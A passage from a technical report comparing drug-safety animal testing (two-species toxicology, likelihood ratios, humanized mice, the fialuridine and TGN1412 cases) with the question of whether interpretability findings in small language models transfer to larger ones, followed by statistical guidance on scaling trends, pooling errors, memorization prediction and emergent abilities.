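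Model size may not be the only reason for this change. Every autoencoder had 16,384 features, so those for larger models had to divide a wider residual stream into the same number. A miss also doesn't always mean that the feature failed to recognize its labeled concept. When Karne checked 60 misses in the 27B model by hand, the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences.

Whether the gap between the two scripts grows with model size depends on the measure. The ratio of Cyrillic misses to Latin misses rises from 1.18 at 1B to 1.33 at 12B and 1.36 at 27B, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference is 8.8 percentage points at 1B, 9.4 at 12B and 8.0 at 27B, with no clear trend.

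## What do several species and humanized animals add in medicine?

Results from Karne's smallest Gemma 3 model only partly predicted results from his largest one. Drug developers have a similar problem when they use animals to predict a drug's effects in people. Many drugs have been tested in both animals and people, so there are data on how often the predictions fail and what a second species adds.

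### The two-species rule

Before human trials, a developer normally tests a new drug for toxicity in two mammal species, a rodent and a non-rodent. The rule comes from M3(R2), a guideline that sets common requirements for Europe, the US and Japan. It was written by ICH, an international council that aligns drug regulation. The animal studies should last at least as long as the trial they support, up to a maximum. EUPATI, a European program that teaches patients about drug development, gives two weeks as the usual minimum. For trials longer than six months, it lists six months of dosing in the rodent and nine in the non-rodent.

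The rodent is usually a rat, and the non-rodent is usually a dog or a monkey. Prior, Baldrick and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities for use of one species for longer-term toxicology testing*, list the main exceptions in the ICH guidelines:

| Situation | What the guidelines accept |
|---|---|
| A biological drug, such as an antibody, that is active in only one test species | That species alone |
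| A biological drug with similar or well-understood toxicity in both species in short studies | One species for the long studies, preferably the rodent |
| An antibody against a virus or bacterium | A short study in one species |
| Some cancer drugs that damage the DNA of dividing cells | One rodent species, case by case |
| Certain small exploratory trials | One species, usually a rodent |

The exceptions for biological drugs follow from how these drugs work. An antibody binds very selectively to its target, so an animal without that target can't show what happens when the antibody binds. Prior and colleagues collected data on 172 drug candidates, including 46 antibodies, from 18 organizations. Developers had tested 32 of the antibodies in a single species, a monkey in 30 cases.

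### How often human toxicity shows up in animals

In *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000) compiled 221 toxicities that 150 drugs had caused in people during development at 12 companies. They included a toxicity only if it ended development, limited the dose, required doctors to monitor drug levels, or restricted which patients could take the drug. Company staff then judged whether the animal studies had shown harm to the same organ.

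| Animals that showed the toxicity | Share of human toxicities |
|---|---|
| Both the rodent and the non-rodent | 36% |
| Only the non-rodent | 27% |
| Only the rodent | 7% |
| Neither | 30% |

Rodents therefore showed 43% of the toxicities, non-rodents showed 63%, and 70% appeared in at least one of the two groups (71% in the abstract). Adding non-rodents to rodent tests raises the share from 43% to 70%, but adding rodents to non-rodent tests raises it only from 63% to 70%.

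The two species also tend to miss the same toxicities. If their misses were independent, both would miss

0.57 × 0.37 = 21%

of the cases, but the actual figure was 30%. This makes sense because the two kinds of test share several weaknesses. Olson and colleagues point out that the animals are young, healthy and genetically similar, while patients are usually sick and vary a lot. Animals also can't describe their symptoms.

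A toxic effect seems more likely to occur in people if it appears in more than one animal species. Olson and colleagues cite a 1962 study of six drugs in which toxicities seen only in rats rarely occurred in people, but about 70% of those seen in both rats and dogs did.

### What is a clean animal result worth?

Olson and colleagues studied only drugs that had harmed people, so their data can't be used to work out how often animal tests wrongly indicate toxicity or how reliably a negative result indicates safety. They acknowledge this limitation and say that collecting the missing data was impractical. Bailey, Thew and Balls (2013) argue in *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology* that figures like these aren't enough to establish whether animal tests are informative. A test that called every drug toxic would detect 100% of the dangerous ones but couldn't distinguish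 them from safe ones.

Measuring how well animal tests predict toxicity in people requires two quantities. Sensitivity, which Olson and colleagues reported, is the share of drugs toxic in people that are also toxic in the animal. Specificity is the share of drugs not toxic in people that are also not toxic in the animal. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 drugs damage the human liver.

| | Toxic in people | Not toxic in people | Total |
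|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic in dogs | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Not toxic in dogs | 90 | 897 | 987 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 10/100 = 10%, and the specificity is 897/900 = 99.7%. A likelihood ratio compares how often a given test result occurs in the two groups of drugs:

ratio for a toxic result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.10 / 0.0033 = 30

ratio for a clean result = specificity / (1 − sensitivity) = 0.997 / 0.90 = 1.11

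A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Before any test, a drug in this example has a 10% chance of damaging the human liver. A toxic result in dogs raises that chance to 77% (10/13), but a clean result lowers it only to 9.1% (90/987), so a clean result is almost no evidence that the drug is safe for the liver.

The example is close to what Bailey and colleagues found for dogs. They used public data on 2,366 drugs and calculated both ratios for 436 kinds of effect. The ratio for a toxic result had a median of about 28 and ranged from 4.7 to 549. The ratio for a clean result had a median of 1.11 and never exceeded 1.92.

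Bailey and Thew worked for a group that campaigns against animal experiments, and a charity that promotes alternatives to them paid for the data. That isn't a reason to reject the calculation, but the data do have problems. All the drugs had reached the market, and a drug that looks dangerous in dogs often doesn't get that far. The human data also include reports from very many patients. A few dozen healthy dogs are very unlikely to show an effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, so we would expect low sensitivity. Olson and colleagues counted only significant toxicities found during development, which is probably one reason their figure for non-rodents is so much higher.

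Defenders of animal testing can point to a 2017 industry analysis that Prior and colleagues cite. When neither species showed toxicity in an organ, people didn't either in 86% of cases. When animals did show toxicity, people did in 43% of cases. The 86% doesn't by itself show that a clean animal result is informative, because the corresponding figure in the invented example is 91%, and the clean result there was nearly worthless.

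To interpret the 86%, we need to know how often the animals showed toxicity. If they did in half of the cases, the overall risk was

0.5 × 43% + 0.5 × 14% ≈ 29%,

and a clean result cut it by half, to 14%. If they did in only 5% of cases, the overall risk was about 15%, and a clean result barely changed it. Whether clean animal results are useful therefore depends on a number that neither headline figure contains.

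### What did the second species add?

For 125 of the drugs that Prior and colleagues studied, developers used two species at every stage of testing. The researchers asked whether, in hindsight, one species would have been enough to make the same decisions. Company staff said yes for 81 of the 122 drugs with an answer. For small molecules, they chose the rodent 25 times and the non-rodent 31 times, so a developer couldn't have dropped the same species every time.

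These are opinions given after the fact, and a blinded exercise by the same group is better evidence. Expert panels saw only the early results for 35 drugs and decided whether the long-term studies could have used a single species. They would have dropped a species for 22 drugs. They then looked at the long-term results, and for five of the 22, new toxicity had appeared in the species they would have dropped. All five were among the 14 small molecules; the other eight of the 22 were biological drugs and peptides.

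So for small molecules, testing in a second species revealed something new in about a third of the cases in which experts thought it unnecessary. These findings don't mean people would have been harmed. One of the five was idiopathic canine polyarteritis, an inflammation of the arteries in dogs with no known cause, which may have no relevance to people. Prior and colleagues recorded only which organs were affected, not how badly or at what dose, and all five drugs were still in development.

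The two species also agreed less often than one might expect. In the early studies, 45 of 115 drugs either affected the same or nearly the same organs in both species or were toxic in neither. The data therefore support testing small molecules in a second species, but they provide little evidence of how well either species predicts effects in people.

### One protocol in six laboratories

Results can also fail to carry over because of how a laboratory works or which animals it uses. The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) tried to address this in the search for drugs that protect the brain after a stroke. In Lyden and colleagues' *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates* (2023), six laboratories tested six treatments on 2,615 mice and rats. They assigned animals to treatments at random, and the people scoring the outcomes didn't know which treatment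 each animal had received.

In every animal, the researchers blocked an artery in the brain for an hour and then reopened it, to imitate a stroke in which doctors remove the clot. The main measure, taken four weeks later, was the corner test, which records which way an animal turns when it walks into a corner. NeuroNews' *Uric acid-based neuroprotective agent demonstrates promise in large animal study* reports that the researchers reviewed each treatment after enrolling 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the animals, and could stop testing it early.

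The network had planned to use only young, healthy mice. According to *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (2026), the network's steering committee changed the plan after the first stage to match human patients better. It added old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure in stages two and three, and healthy young rats in stage four.

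Three treatments dropped out after the second stage and two after the third (Medical Xpress, 2023), leaving only uric acid, a natural antioxidant. It improved results only on the corner test and showed no benefit on the secondary measures, which included the size of the brain injury on scans and a walking task. *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025), a later analysis of SPAN animals, reports that the benefit held across different groups. This analysis isn't an independent replication, because the animals came from the same trial.

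Reports also differed on the next step. Medical Xpress reported that the investigators wanted more animal studies before any human trial, while Clinical Research News' *Multi-Lab Preclinical Model Aims To Solve The Reproducibility Crisis* (2023) reported that the University of Iowa was already moving uric acid into clinical trials. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (2025) describes an earlier human trial as neutral overall, with a benefit only in a subgroup of 45 patients whose doctors had removed the clot mechanically. The researchers chose this subgroup after the trial, so the result is weak evidence, but these are the patients SPAN's method imitates.

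SPAN was probably most useful for eliminating candidates. All six treatments had seemed promising enough to include, but five failed under stricter conditions. The sixth still needs a human trial, because mice and rats are both rodents and may differ from people in the same ways.

### From animal studies to approved treatments

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments tested in animals. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a study in people, 40% a randomized trial, and 5% regulatory approval.

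The rate was 20% for cancer but only 1% for diseases of the circulatory system, which included stroke and accounted for more than half of the treatments. The cancer figure is based on 15 treatments, so it could easily be off by a lot.

Ineichen and colleagues also report "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and people, which seems hard to square with 5% approval. The 86% doesn't mean that 86% of treatments that worked in animals also worked in people. It is a relative risk, calculated for 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each:

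relative risk = share of clinical studies with positive results / share of animal studies with positive results.

79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomized trials. A pooled ratio can be close to 1 even if the animal results don't predict which treatments will work in people. For example, one treatment might do better in animals and another in people, and the differences would partly cancel out. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak designs made both the animal studies and the early human studies look too positive.

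The 5% is also hard to interpret. Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so we don't know whether they would have worked. Companies abandon some drugs for commercial reasons. The sample came from reviews about translation, which researchers may be more likely to write in fields that have had some success. The 5% is better read as a result of the whole process than as the accuracy of animal experiments.

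A newer review of treatments for acute injuries, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026), found a similarly low rate. Of 1,257 studies in small rodents, 20% had led to human trials. Among 83 drugs with enough data from human trials, three were new drugs approved for the use tested in the animals, and four more were qualified successes. Another 29 had approval for a different use.

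Regulators have begun to rely less on animals. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a roadmap for replacing many animal safety tests with methods such as computer models and lab-grown human cells, starting with antibodies, and aimed to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. So far the change is partial. FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* lists the situations in which its drug center will consider fewer animals, fewer species or non-animal methods, and encourages companies to discuss their plans with reviewers first. The two-species rule in M3(R2) still stands. The NC3Rs' *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*, run by a British center for reducing animal research, is still examining whether one species could be enough for long-term drug studies under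 that rule.

### Fialuridine and mice with human livers

A drug can pass tests in several species and still kill people. In 1993, 15 patients with hepatitis B took fialuridine, an antiviral drug, in a trial planned to last six months. The first eight weeks went well, but then seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and the other two survived only with liver transplants.

Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, report that researchers had tested fialuridine in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys before the clinical trial. A later review of all the animal data found no sign that the drug would cause liver failure in patients. After the trial, researchers gave rats about 2,000 times the highest human dose for ten weeks, and the rats tolerated it well.

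More species would not necessarily have helped. *TGN1412*, a review of failed drug trials, reports that the animal tests had also included woodchucks. It also describes an earlier pilot study in which 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks without any initial sign of liver damage. So even a test in humans missed the problem because it was too short.

The difference between species is probably due to a protein that carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Human mitochondria seem to have this protein in their membranes, but rodent mitochondria don't.

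Xu and colleagues tested whether mice with human liver cells would have revealed the danger of fialuridine. They used mice with almost no immune system and a gene that made their liver cells vulnerable to another drug. A short course of that drug killed the mouse liver cells, and transplanted human liver cells grew in their place. The mice given the highest dose of fialuridine had livers that were, on average, more than 90% human.

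Ordinary mice of the same strain tolerated this dose for 14 days. The 15 mice with human livers were all lethargic by the third day, several had jaundice, and one died, so the researchers stopped on day four. A blood marker of liver damage was 11 times as high as in the ordinary mice. Lower doses caused milder damage, which was still detectable at 10 times the human dose.

Several further results make it likely that the human cells were responsible:

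- The damage appeared only in the human parts of the liver, and the remaining mouse tissue looked normal.
- Mice with more human liver cells had higher levels of lactate, another sign of the toxicity (the correlation was 0.86).
- Sofosbuvir, a related drug that doesn't harm the human liver, didn't harm these mice either.

The sofosbuvir control is especially useful. Without it, the transplanted livers might simply have been fragile enough for any similar drug to damage them.

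Still, two drugs are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and the researchers knew in advance which was dangerous and which was safe. *Advancements in stem cell-derived hepatocyte-like cell models for hepatotoxicity testing* (2021) describes other studies in which liver damage in humanized mice resembled the damage in people, but finding a match in retrospect is easier than correctly predicting what a new drug will do.

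### TGN1412 and the missing response in monkeys

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a protein on their surface called CD28. In its first human trial, in London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. All six needed intensive care for organ failure, and all survived.

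The monkey had seemed suitable because the antibody binds to monkey CD28 as well as to human CD28. Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010) later traced the failure to a particular group of T cells. In people, these cells carry CD28 and release inflammatory signals when TGN1412 binds to it. In the monkeys used for testing, these cells have lost CD28, so the dangerous response couldn't occur.

The developers had checked that the animal had the drug's target and that the drug could bind to it. They also needed to know whether the target was present on the cells that would cause the harm. If a second species had also lacked the target on those cells, seeing no harm in it would only have added false confidence.

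### What humanizing fixes and what it leaves animal

A humanized animal can correct a known difference between species in one part of the body. It also lets researchers run a well-controlled experiment by comparing animals that are nearly the same except for the human part. If only the humanized animals fall ill, the human part is probably involved. Comparing a mouse with a dog can't show this, because the two differ in almost everything.

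Mice with human livers still have mouse hearts, kidneys and hormones. Xu and colleagues note that their mice can't reveal toxicity that involves the immune system, because they hardly have one. They would therefore have been no use for testing TGN1412. Other mice carry human immune cells instead, but *Advanced In Vitro Models for Preclinical Drug Safety* (2024) warns that immune signals and their receptors may not match between species. For example, a human cell may not respond to a mouse signal.

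Researchers also have to decide which part of the animal to humanize. This was easy for fialuridine by 2014, because they already knew it had caused liver failure in patients. For a new drug, a panel of mice, each with a different human organ, could miss a toxicity that depends on an organ the panel leaves out, or on two human organs acting together.

### The counterparts in language models

Wang and colleagues compared circuit research to the study of model organisms, but the more detailed analogy below comes from this report's author. The medical papers don't discuss language models.

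A suite such as Pythia is most like several sizes of one species, because its models share their training data and most of their design. A second family, such as OLMo or Qwen, is more like a second species. Agreement between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B could result from something peculiar to Pythia, and adding more sizes wouldn't reveal this. Agreement between Pythia and OLMo is harder to explain this way. But the two families aren't independent, since both are transformers that learned to predict similar kinds of text. Both may fail to represent a third family for the same reason, much as tests in rodents and dogs missed the same toxicities more often than chance would predict.

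The TGN1412 case has a parallel in attention heads that look right but do something else. An induction head found in a small model, like CD28 in a monkey, may not do the same job in the task that matters. The rule about relevant species also carries over fairly well. A model that can't do a task isn't relevant for studying how larger models do it.

The likelihood ratios suggest treating positive and negative results separately. Suppose ablating a kind of head ruins performance in a small model. To know what this implies for a large model, we need to know how often the effect recurs there, and how often heads that didn't matter in the small model matter in the large one. Researchers rarely measure the second rate because they usually start with a mechanism they have already found. Olson and colleagues had the same gap in their data.

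#### Small models made from large ones

The closest counterpart to a humanized animal is probably a small model made from a large one. In pruning, developers remove layers, heads or neurons from the large model and keep some of its weights. In distillation, they train a small model to reproduce the large model's outputs. Meta used both for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, which it pruned from an 8B model and then trained partly on the outputs of that model and a 70B model.

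Pruning is closer to humanizing than distillation is, because the small model keeps parts of the large one. Distillation only requires similar outputs, which the small model could produce by a different mechanism. The parts kept in pruning can also change, since developers normally train the pruned model further to recover lost performance.

Researchers could use controls like Xu's to test whether such a model is a better stand-in. They could compare it with a model of the same size and design trained from scratch on the same text. If the pruned model has a circuit that matches the large model's and the control doesn't, the inherited weights are probably the reason. They should also include a mechanism the large model is known to lack, to check that the method doesn't find a match for everything.

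#### Carrying directions between sizes

Another approach is to translate a direction from one model's activations into another's. Researchers run both models on the same text and fit a map from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger one's:

large state ≈ W × small state + b,

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. If v is a direction in the small model, moving its state by v moves the predicted large state by

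[W(x + v) + b] − [Wx + b] = Wv.

The corresponding direction in the large model is therefore Wv. The map can also change the number of dimensions, unlike the rotations McCann used between models of equal width.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used maps of this kind to move probes, steering directions and whole sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. Starting a large model's autoencoder from a translated copy of the small model's could cut the compute needed to train it by about 50%. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) similarly transferred steering directions for refusal from smaller to larger models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

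The 50% saving shows that the small model's features are a useful starting point, but it doesn't show that the large model ends up with the same features, because training continues after the transfer and can change them. A flexible map might also make two models look more alike than they are. The best check is to find the direction separately in the large model and compare its effects on the model's outputs with those of the translated direction, using a random direction as a control.

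This method can save compute, but unlike a humanized mouse, it requires access to the large model from the start, because researchers have to record that model's activations to fit the map.

#### Where the comparison fails

Doctors test drugs in animals first because a mistake in people can be fatal. Ablating a head in a large model with open weights carries no comparable risk. Researchers can damage a copy of the model in many ways, then start again with an identical copy. If a finding from Pythia-160M matters for a 70B open model, they can usually test it there directly. Lieberum and colleagues showed with Chinchilla that the standard methods run at this size, although the resulting explanation was incomplete.

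Medical success rates shouldn't serve as estimates of how often interpretability findings carry over between models. A 5% approval rate reflects the cost of trials, commercial decisions and differences between species, and most of these have no equivalent in a comparison of two language models.

The analogy with animal testing is closer when the large model is closed. Outside researchers can't alter its activations, so they have to study other models and hope the results carry over, much as toxicologists do with animals. But the developer's staff can experiment on the large model directly, and one well-controlled ablation there would be better evidence than agreement among several other models.

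## What does a convincing trend across size look like?

Researchers who find a mechanism in small models usually want to draw conclusions about larger ones. Comparing two sizes shows only whether those two differ. To say anything about an untested size, researchers need a trend over several sizes and some reason to expect it to continue. Most of the requirements below follow from problems that came up in the studies of circuits, neurons and features.

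| Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every model can do the task | Treating failure at the task as a different mechanism |
| The measure means the same thing at every size | Treating a larger number of heads or layers as a change in the mechanism |
| Several runs at each size | Mistaking differences between seeds for an effect of size |
| A control component, measured in the same way | Crediting the mechanism with a change that affects the whole model |
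| The trend appears within one family and again in a second | Mistaking a difference between families for an effect of size, or one family's peculiarity for a general rule |
| A prediction of the largest model's value before anyone measures it | Choosing whichever measure or curve happens to fit |

### Keeping the measure comparable

A single model that can't do the task can create an apparent trend across size. In the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, transfer efficiency between word frequencies was 81% in Pythia-70M and 93% to 97% in the four larger models. But the 70M model copied the right word only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on how common the words were, while the others did so at least 93% of the time. The uncertainty ranges for the four larger models all overlap, so there may be no trend among them.

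Larger models usually have more heads and layers, so a share of the total effect is a better measure than a count of heads, and depth is better given as a fraction of the number of layers.

Even a share can mislead if its trend depends on one definition. In the same experiment, the accuracy kept by the connections common to all five conditions fell steadily as models grew, as if the shared mechanism were disappearing. When the researchers also counted connections found in only three or four conditions, the decline disappeared above 70M. A trend that disappears under another reasonable definition probably reflects the definition more than the models.

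Suppose ablating a circuit does less damage in larger models. As a control, researchers could ablate an equal number of random heads from the same layers. If this also does less damage in larger models, those models may just be more robust to losing any head. Researchers should therefore look at how the difference in damage between the circuit and the control changes with size.

### A worked example

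Suppose a circuit accounts for 82% of an effect in Pythia-160M, 78% in the 410M model, 75% in the 1B model and 70% in the 2.8B model. (These numbers are invented.) Let y be this percentage and x the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, so that adding 1 to x means a tenfold larger model. The x values are 8.20, 8.61, 9.00 and 9.45, with an average of 8.82. Fitting a straight line gives

slope = sum of (x − average x)(y − average y) / sum of (x − average x)² = −8.05 / 0.848 ≈ −9.5.

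The circuit's share falls by about 9.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

Whether this decline is real depends on how much runs of the same size differ. Suppose their standard deviation is 5 points. With one run per size,

95% interval for the slope = −9.5 ± 1.96 × 5 / √0.848 ≈ −20 to +1,

so the data are compatible with a steep decline or with none. Averaging nine runs at each size divides the error by three and narrows the interval to about −13 to −6.

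The four points happen to lie within half a point of the line, which could mislead someone with only one run per size. Standard regression software estimates the noise from these distances and would report an interval of about −11.4 to −7.5, narrower than the one for nine runs. But if runs differ by 5 points, four points fall this close to a line less than 1% of the time, so repeated runs are needed to measure the scatter.

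Pythia currently falls in between, with ten runs at 160M and 410M but only one at each larger size. If the averages were the same, the interval would be about −16 to −3, which is enough to suggest a decline but too wide to show how steep it is.

#### Projecting the line to 70B

A model with 70 billion parameters has an x value 2.03 above the average of the four, so the line gives

76.25 − 9.5 × 2.03 ≈ 57%,

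where 76.25 is the average of the four percentages. With one run per size, the uncertainty is

1.96 × 5 × √(1/4 + 2.03² / 0.848) ≈ 22 points

in either direction. With nine runs it is about 7 points.

These ranges are for the average of many hypothetical 70B runs. A single 70B model would vary around that average, which widens the ranges to about 24 and 12 points. A measured value of 47% would therefore not contradict the prediction, even with nine runs at each smaller size.

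All of this holds only if the line stays straight. The 70B model is 25 times larger than the largest model in the example, which is only 17.5 times larger than the smallest. More seeds would make the line more precise, but they can't show that it continues. Size also may not be the cause of the trend, because Pythia's learning rates and training tokens per parameter fall as models grow. A 70B model from another developer wouldn't necessarily continue those patterns.

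#### Predicting the largest model first

Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that correct predictions are the main way to judge a scientific theory, and that AI researchers rarely make predictions before training a model. The main exception is training loss, which developers routinely predict from smaller runs. Biderman and colleagues suggest asking how any other property could be predicted the same way.

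A successful prediction is good evidence for a trend only if other plausible trends would have led to a different prediction. In the invented example, a researcher could fit the line to the three smaller models and predict the fourth. The line gives 71% at 2.8B, close to the measured 70%. With one run per size, any result from 52% to 89% would have been compatible with the prediction, including the 78% expected if the share had stayed at its average for the smaller models. With nine runs per size, the range is 65% to 77%, which at least excludes that alternative.

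### Constants, drifts and jumps

If a property is constant across model sizes, researchers might reasonably expect it to be the same in a somewhat larger model. But failing to find a significant slope doesn't show that the property is constant. A confidence interval of −20 to +1 points per tenfold increase in size includes zero, but it also includes a 20-point drop. A narrow interval around zero, over a wide range of sizes and in two model families, would be much better evidence.

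A result that stays constant across several model sizes can still change at the next size, even if it was measured well. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested whether Pythia models do better on questions whose terms occur often in the training data. This relationship appeared in models of 2.8B parameters and above, but only after about 65,000 training steps, and was largely absent from smaller models. A researcher who had tested only the models up to 1.4B would have found little effect at any size and might have expected little at 2.8B.

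If a quantity changes smoothly with model size, we can estimate its value for larger models, with a range that widens the further we extrapolate. The estimate is most useful just beyond the measured sizes, where a straight line and a gentle curve still give similar answers. Further out, the choice of curve can matter more than the measurements. Many of these quantities also have limits, since a share of an effect or of a head's attention normally has to stay between 0 and 1.

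Trott found a drift of this kind in previous-token heads, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The highest attention score rose by 0.07 for each unit of log model size, with a standard error of 0.01. If the logarithm is to base 10, the score rises by about 0.05 to 0.09 for each tenfold increase in size. With this many seeds, the rise is clear, but the study meets few of the other requirements. It takes the highest score from more heads in larger models, has no control component, and tests only Pythia models.

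A jump justifies the weakest conclusions about larger models. If a mechanism is absent at 410M and present at 1B and 2.8B, the change probably happened between 410M and 1B, and models below that range are poor stand-ins for those above it. Researchers can reasonably expect the mechanism in a 7B model too, but another change could occur between 2.8B and 7B. They also need several sizes on each side of the change to tell a jump from a steep drift, and the comparison of Qwen2.5 models didn't have them.

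### The pooling error

Combining results from all model sizes in a single analysis provides more data, but it can be badly misleading. Across the five Pythia models studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits that contained a larger share of the model's connections also had more connections common to all five word-frequency conditions. The correlation was 0.96 across the models but averaged 0.01 within individual models.

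The averages for each model explain the difference:

| Model | Share of the model's connections in the circuit | Share of the circuit common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 73.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 50.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 36.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 38.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 27.2% |

The five models rank in the same order in both columns, so pooling their circuits gives a strong correlation. But within the 410M model, a circuit's size hardly predicts how much of it is common to all conditions. The pooled analysis includes many circuits but only five independent comparisons, one per model. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

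Correlations between a circuit's structure and its performance reversed or disappeared within models for 47 of 80 pairs of measures. Correlations between structure and internal representations did so for 66 of 80 pairs.

The five models also don't show that size itself causes the differences. Larger Pythia models tend to have more connections, do the task better and contain more redundant routes, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say that five models are too few to separate these effects. They suspect that ability at the task matters most. Pythia-1B is about six times larger than Pythia-160M, but the two have similar numbers of connections (about 10,000 and 11,000) and gave similar results on how circuits perform.

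Pooling model families can create a trend across size in the same way. Suppose a circuit explains 80% of an effect in each of four Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, and 60% in each of four models from another family, from 7B to 70B. Neither family changes with size, but a single line fitted through all eight models would slope down by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, slightly more than in the worked example. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a line within each family and comparing the slopes.

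### Predicting a large model from smaller or unfinished ones

A researcher could look at an early checkpoint of the large model instead of extrapolating from smaller models. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for predicting which passages of training data Pythia-12B would memorize by the end of training. A developer would want to know this in advance if the data contain personal information.

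They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and let it continue with the token it considered most likely at each step. If the next 32 tokens all matched the original, the model had memorized the sequence. A smaller or unfinished model then served as the predictor, on the assumption that the finished 12B model would memorize the same sequences. Two numbers describe how well this worked:

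precision = sequences that both models memorized / sequences that the predictor memorized

recall = sequences that both models memorized / sequences that the finished 12B model memorized.

Low recall is the more serious problem because the developer doesn't find out about many passages until the large model is finished. The table lists some of the predictors in order of the compute needed to train them. The compute figures use the standard approximation and leave out the matrices that convert tokens to and from numbers.

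| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.2% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1B model | 7% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 11% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 22% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 57% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
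| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Finished smaller models generally did better for the same compute. The first 12B checkpoint in the test had slightly lower recall than the finished 1B model, which took less than half as much compute to train. The finished 6.9B model also beat a 12B checkpoint that had used about the same amount. (At least part of the checkpoint analysis covered only the first 23 million sequences, which every checkpoint had already seen, so the two kinds of predictor may not have faced exactly the same text.)

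These figures correct an earlier draft, which reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman, Khan and colleagues still cite the study as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller finished models do. The corrected paper supports a similar claim only at very small budgets, where partly trained larger models predicted better than smaller models given the same compute. Between about 1% and 10% of the 12B model's compute, size made no difference. From about 10%, the smallest model that could use the budget was the best predictor.

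Because precision is high and recall is low, a positive result from a small model is more useful than a negative one. If Pythia-70M has memorized a passage, the 12B model almost certainly will too. But the 12B model may well memorize passages that the 70M model hasn't, since the 70M model memorized only about 20% of the passages that the 12B model did.

We don't know whether mechanisms follow the same pattern as memorization. A head keeps its position throughout a run, which gives checkpoints an advantage for circuits that doesn't matter for memorized text. But heads in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B lost their functions during training, so the heads identified in an early checkpoint could be the wrong ones. A fair test would compare smaller models and early checkpoints as predictors of the same circuit at equal compute, as Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues did for memorization.

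*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) instead trained a separate transformer to predict from the context whether a model would reproduce a passage. Prediction was easier for larger models and for passages the model hadn't memorized. The method may help explain which passages a finished model memorizes, but a developer who wants a warning before training still needs evidence from smaller or earlier models.

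### Does a sudden ability come from the measure?

Extrapolation would not work if models often gained abilities without warning at a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Addition is a simple example. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

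chance that the whole answer is right = p¹⁰.

If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting all ten digits of an answer right rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, assuming the errors are independent. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly if researchers count only perfect answers, but improves steadily if they count correct digits. Quanta Magazine reports that the digits in models' answers to addition problems did become steadily more accurate as the models grew, but that other scientists don't think this fully explains away emergence.

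Cutoffs on attention-head scores can create false jumps in the same way. If a head counts as a name-mover only when its copy score is above 10%, a gradual rise from 8% to 9% to 11% across three model sizes looks as if a name-mover has suddenly appeared. Reporting the scores along with the number of heads that pass would show whether this has happened.

Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that improvement stayed sudden on about 8% of the tasks that had improved most suddenly in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

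### Seeds near a threshold

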